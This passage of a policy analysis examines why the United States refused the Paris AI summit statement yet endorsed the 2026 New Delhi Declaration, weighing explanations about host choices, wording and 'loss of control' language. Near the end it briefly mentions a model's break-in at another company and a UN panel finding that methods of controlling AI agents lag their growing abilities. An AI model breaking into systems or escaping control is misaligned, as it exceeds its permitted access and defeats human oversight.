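New Delhi is a larger problem for the explanation that US decisions followed the change of president. The same administration refused the Paris text and endorsed the New Delhi text a year later, although both score (d) and its attitude to AI safety had not visibly softened in between. The change of president can explain why the United States became less willing to endorse summit texts, but not why it endorsed this one.

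### What the host governments chose

If the hosts changed the subject, control language should have disappeared from the drafts before Washington could influence them. This is close to proven in the French case. Kraus notes that France began planning its summit well before Trump's election. By late 2023, France had also joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules on general-purpose AI, about 18 months after it had proposed extending the AI Act to cover such systems. Kraus connects the change to the rise of Mistral, a French AI company co-founded by a former secretary of state for digital affairs. He concludes that the Trump administration "cannot singlehandedly explain" the move away from safety.

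The dates in the EU's papers are consistent with this. According to the Council of the European Union, member states authorised the Commission on 2 December 2024 to negotiate the summit's statements, and their officials discussed a draft on 14 January, six days before the inauguration. The first draft may still have included language about control, but it would be odd for France to have removed that language to satisfy Washington and kept everything else that Washington reportedly disliked.

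That last point also counts against a subtler version of the American explanation. Kraus suggests that foreign leaders who wanted to calm relations with Trump might avoid AI policies that went against his priorities, so Washington could influence a text without requesting changes. The Paris statement shows little sign of this, since its title contains the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" and its fourth paragraph calls for reflection on gender equality.

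The host's role in New Delhi is harder to separate from outside pressure. The advisory firm DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons", and that "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's address, is missing from the declaration. It attributes the softening to "external pressure" but doesn't identify the source. The name had already changed by 10 February 2026, when the Council of the European Union circulated a draft containing the new one.

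The United States seems the most likely to have insisted on the renaming, given its reported objections a year earlier, but other governments were also bargaining. According to DGA Group, the EU reportedly withheld support from some of the summit's projects because they duplicated UN work. The renaming matters less for loss of control than it may seem. The declaration would still have been at (d) if the shared library of tools had been called "AI Safety Commons", because a platform's name does not identify any danger. There is no sign that a passage on control was removed along with the word "safety".

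Companies had agreed in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks, but the commitments that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian company Sarvam AI signed in New Delhi covered data on AI's economic effects and the testing of models in more languages. DGA Group found that loss of control was much discussed at side events but largely absent from political and industry leaders' public statements.

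The hosts' choices explain the contents of the last two texts well, but not the American response. CSIS writes that the Trump administration "clearly agrees" with President Macron's shift from rights and risks towards opportunity and investment. France had moved the summit in the direction Vance wanted, and the United States still refused to sign.

### Objections to particular wording

The remaining explanation is that the United States cared about other parts of the texts. Both summits in Trump's second term fit this explanation. The Paris statement contained the language that the administration reportedly disliked, and the New Delhi Declaration dropped or softened most of it. Neither text included loss of control, so the issue made no difference.

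Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, three academics at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, support this reading, partly unintentionally, in their essay *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*. They attribute the American refusal to Vance's wish to move the discussion from safety to opportunity. Yet they also welcome the Paris statement as a shift away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats. If both descriptions are right, Vance and the signatories agreed on the point he pressed hardest, and he must have refused for another reason. Besides a possible charge of ideological bias, they suggest the statement's emphasis on sustainability, which is hard to reconcile with the amount of energy capacity Vance wanted to build for AI.

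This explanation does not fit the AI Seoul Summit. The ministers there recognised AI's environmental footprint, named climate change among the challenges AI could help solve, sought "inclusive governance approaches" and referred to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Their statement thus combined control language with much of the vocabulary that reportedly caused trouble in Paris, and the United States endorsed it without public complaint. Wording therefore began to determine which texts the United States would accept only after the administration changed in January 2025.

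Some analysts think the wording was a pretext. Worldcrunch, in an analysis published just after the Paris summit, put it this way: "The problem isn't the language — it's the worldview." On that view Trump's government was abandoning multilateral diplomacy altogether. The record since then does not bear out the strong version:

- In June 2025 the G7, including the United States, agreed a Statement on AI for Prosperity.
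- In February 2026 the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.
- In June 2026 it hosted a summit on technology supply chains and joined 34 other countries in a statement on AI and economic growth, according to Brookings.

These multilateral texts all emphasize the benefits of AI and contain little or nothing on regulating it. Kraus counted no uses of the word "safety" in the G7 statement, which dealt mainly with power grids and countries missing out on the technology. Worldcrunch's claim is better supported if "worldview" means a dislike of international rules for American companies. The administration also did not join the military AI declaration at A Coruña, about two weeks before it endorsed India's text. Reuters reported that several attendees at A Coruña thought tension between Washington and its European allies had made other countries hesitate over joint agreements too.

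A second objection is that the New Delhi signature may have had nothing to do with wording, because the declaration's commitments were voluntary. Brookings suggests that the endorsement shows the administration is somewhat open to voluntary, non-binding cooperation, even as it rejects binding rules and new governance bodies. The Paris statement was also non-binding, so of these points only the one about governance bodies separates it from New Delhi. In the Paris text, as circulated by the Council of the European Union, participants reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, and acknowledged the work of the UN, UNESCO, the OECD and several other bodies. The New Delhi text refers to "existing international and other initiatives" without naming any, and its new platforms are for sharing tools and research.

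At a meeting of G20 commerce ministers in North Carolina on 1 September 2026, American officials urged other members to avoid new rules for AI, according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). Stan's *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026) cites a White House official who said that Washington would press members not to set up new oversight bodies, ahead of the leaders' summit in Miami in December. Of the reported complaints about the Paris text, the one about international governance is the best supported, because officials have kept repeating it in their own words. The complaint about inclusion and climate rests more on press reports and on Kratsios's remark in New Delhi about "climate or equity".

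New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) describes the American and British refusals as "tech protectionism". The table cannot show whether the motive was commercial in this way or a principled dislike of global governance, since either would lead to the same two decisions.

### The missing case

The Biden administration endorsed every summit declaration it received, whether or not the text mentioned loss of control. The Trump administration has received two declarations, neither of which mentions it, and endorsed only one. Its decision on a declaration that names loss of control would reveal the most about its view of the risk, and the four explanations imply different decisions.

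| If this explanation is right | Likely response to a declaration that names loss of control |
|---|---|
| Diplomacy follows domestic definitions | Refuse or dilute it before September 2026; accept it after the White House accord of that month |
| The change of administration decides | Refuse it |
| The hosts choose the subject | No answer, because this accounts for what is in a text and not for who signs it |
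| The United States objects to other wording | Endorse it if the rest of the text is acceptable |

The nearest substitute is the second *International AI Safety Report*, which came from an international process and treats loss of control as a risk. The United States declined to support it in February 2026, within three weeks of endorsing the New Delhi document, which did not name that risk. This is the best available evidence that loss of control itself was a problem for the administration.

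The decision is still weak evidence, because a general American retreat from international bodies would have led to the same result. The report also covers so many subjects, from biological weapons to reliability, that nobody can say which of them, if any, was the obstacle.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, offers a little more evidence. Human oversight was on the agenda, and the UN's scientific panel presented a report that found reliable methods of controlling AI agents were lagging behind the agents' growing abilities. According to Brookings, the United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke about adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. As far as the Brookings summary shows, she did not address control, but most short speeches at such meetings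 leave out most of the agenda.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is evidence to the contrary. By signing the text that Mascellino described, Trump accepted control language, at least when the duties fell on American companies and no foreign government was involved. Less than three weeks earlier, he had said that he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, according to *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026). The two positions are compatible, because a government can take a model's break-in at another company seriously and still think extinction far-fetched. But anyone predicting from his remarks would not have expected the accord.

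If domestic definitions shaped diplomacy, the effects of the accord should have begun to show abroad by now. But two months is a short time, and there has been one major occasion, the meeting with Xi in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent described an agreement there about military decisions, not the danger named in the accord.

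Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, which EconoTimes reports would call for human intervention and incident reporting, may finally present this administration with language on AI control through the G20. An American endorsement would rule out a settled refusal to name the risk. Rejection would not show that such a refusal exists, because Washington already opposes new G20 oversight of AI and would have reason to reject the compact whatever it contained on control. A short, voluntary declaration that named loss of control and created no new body would better test whether the administration is willing to name the risk.
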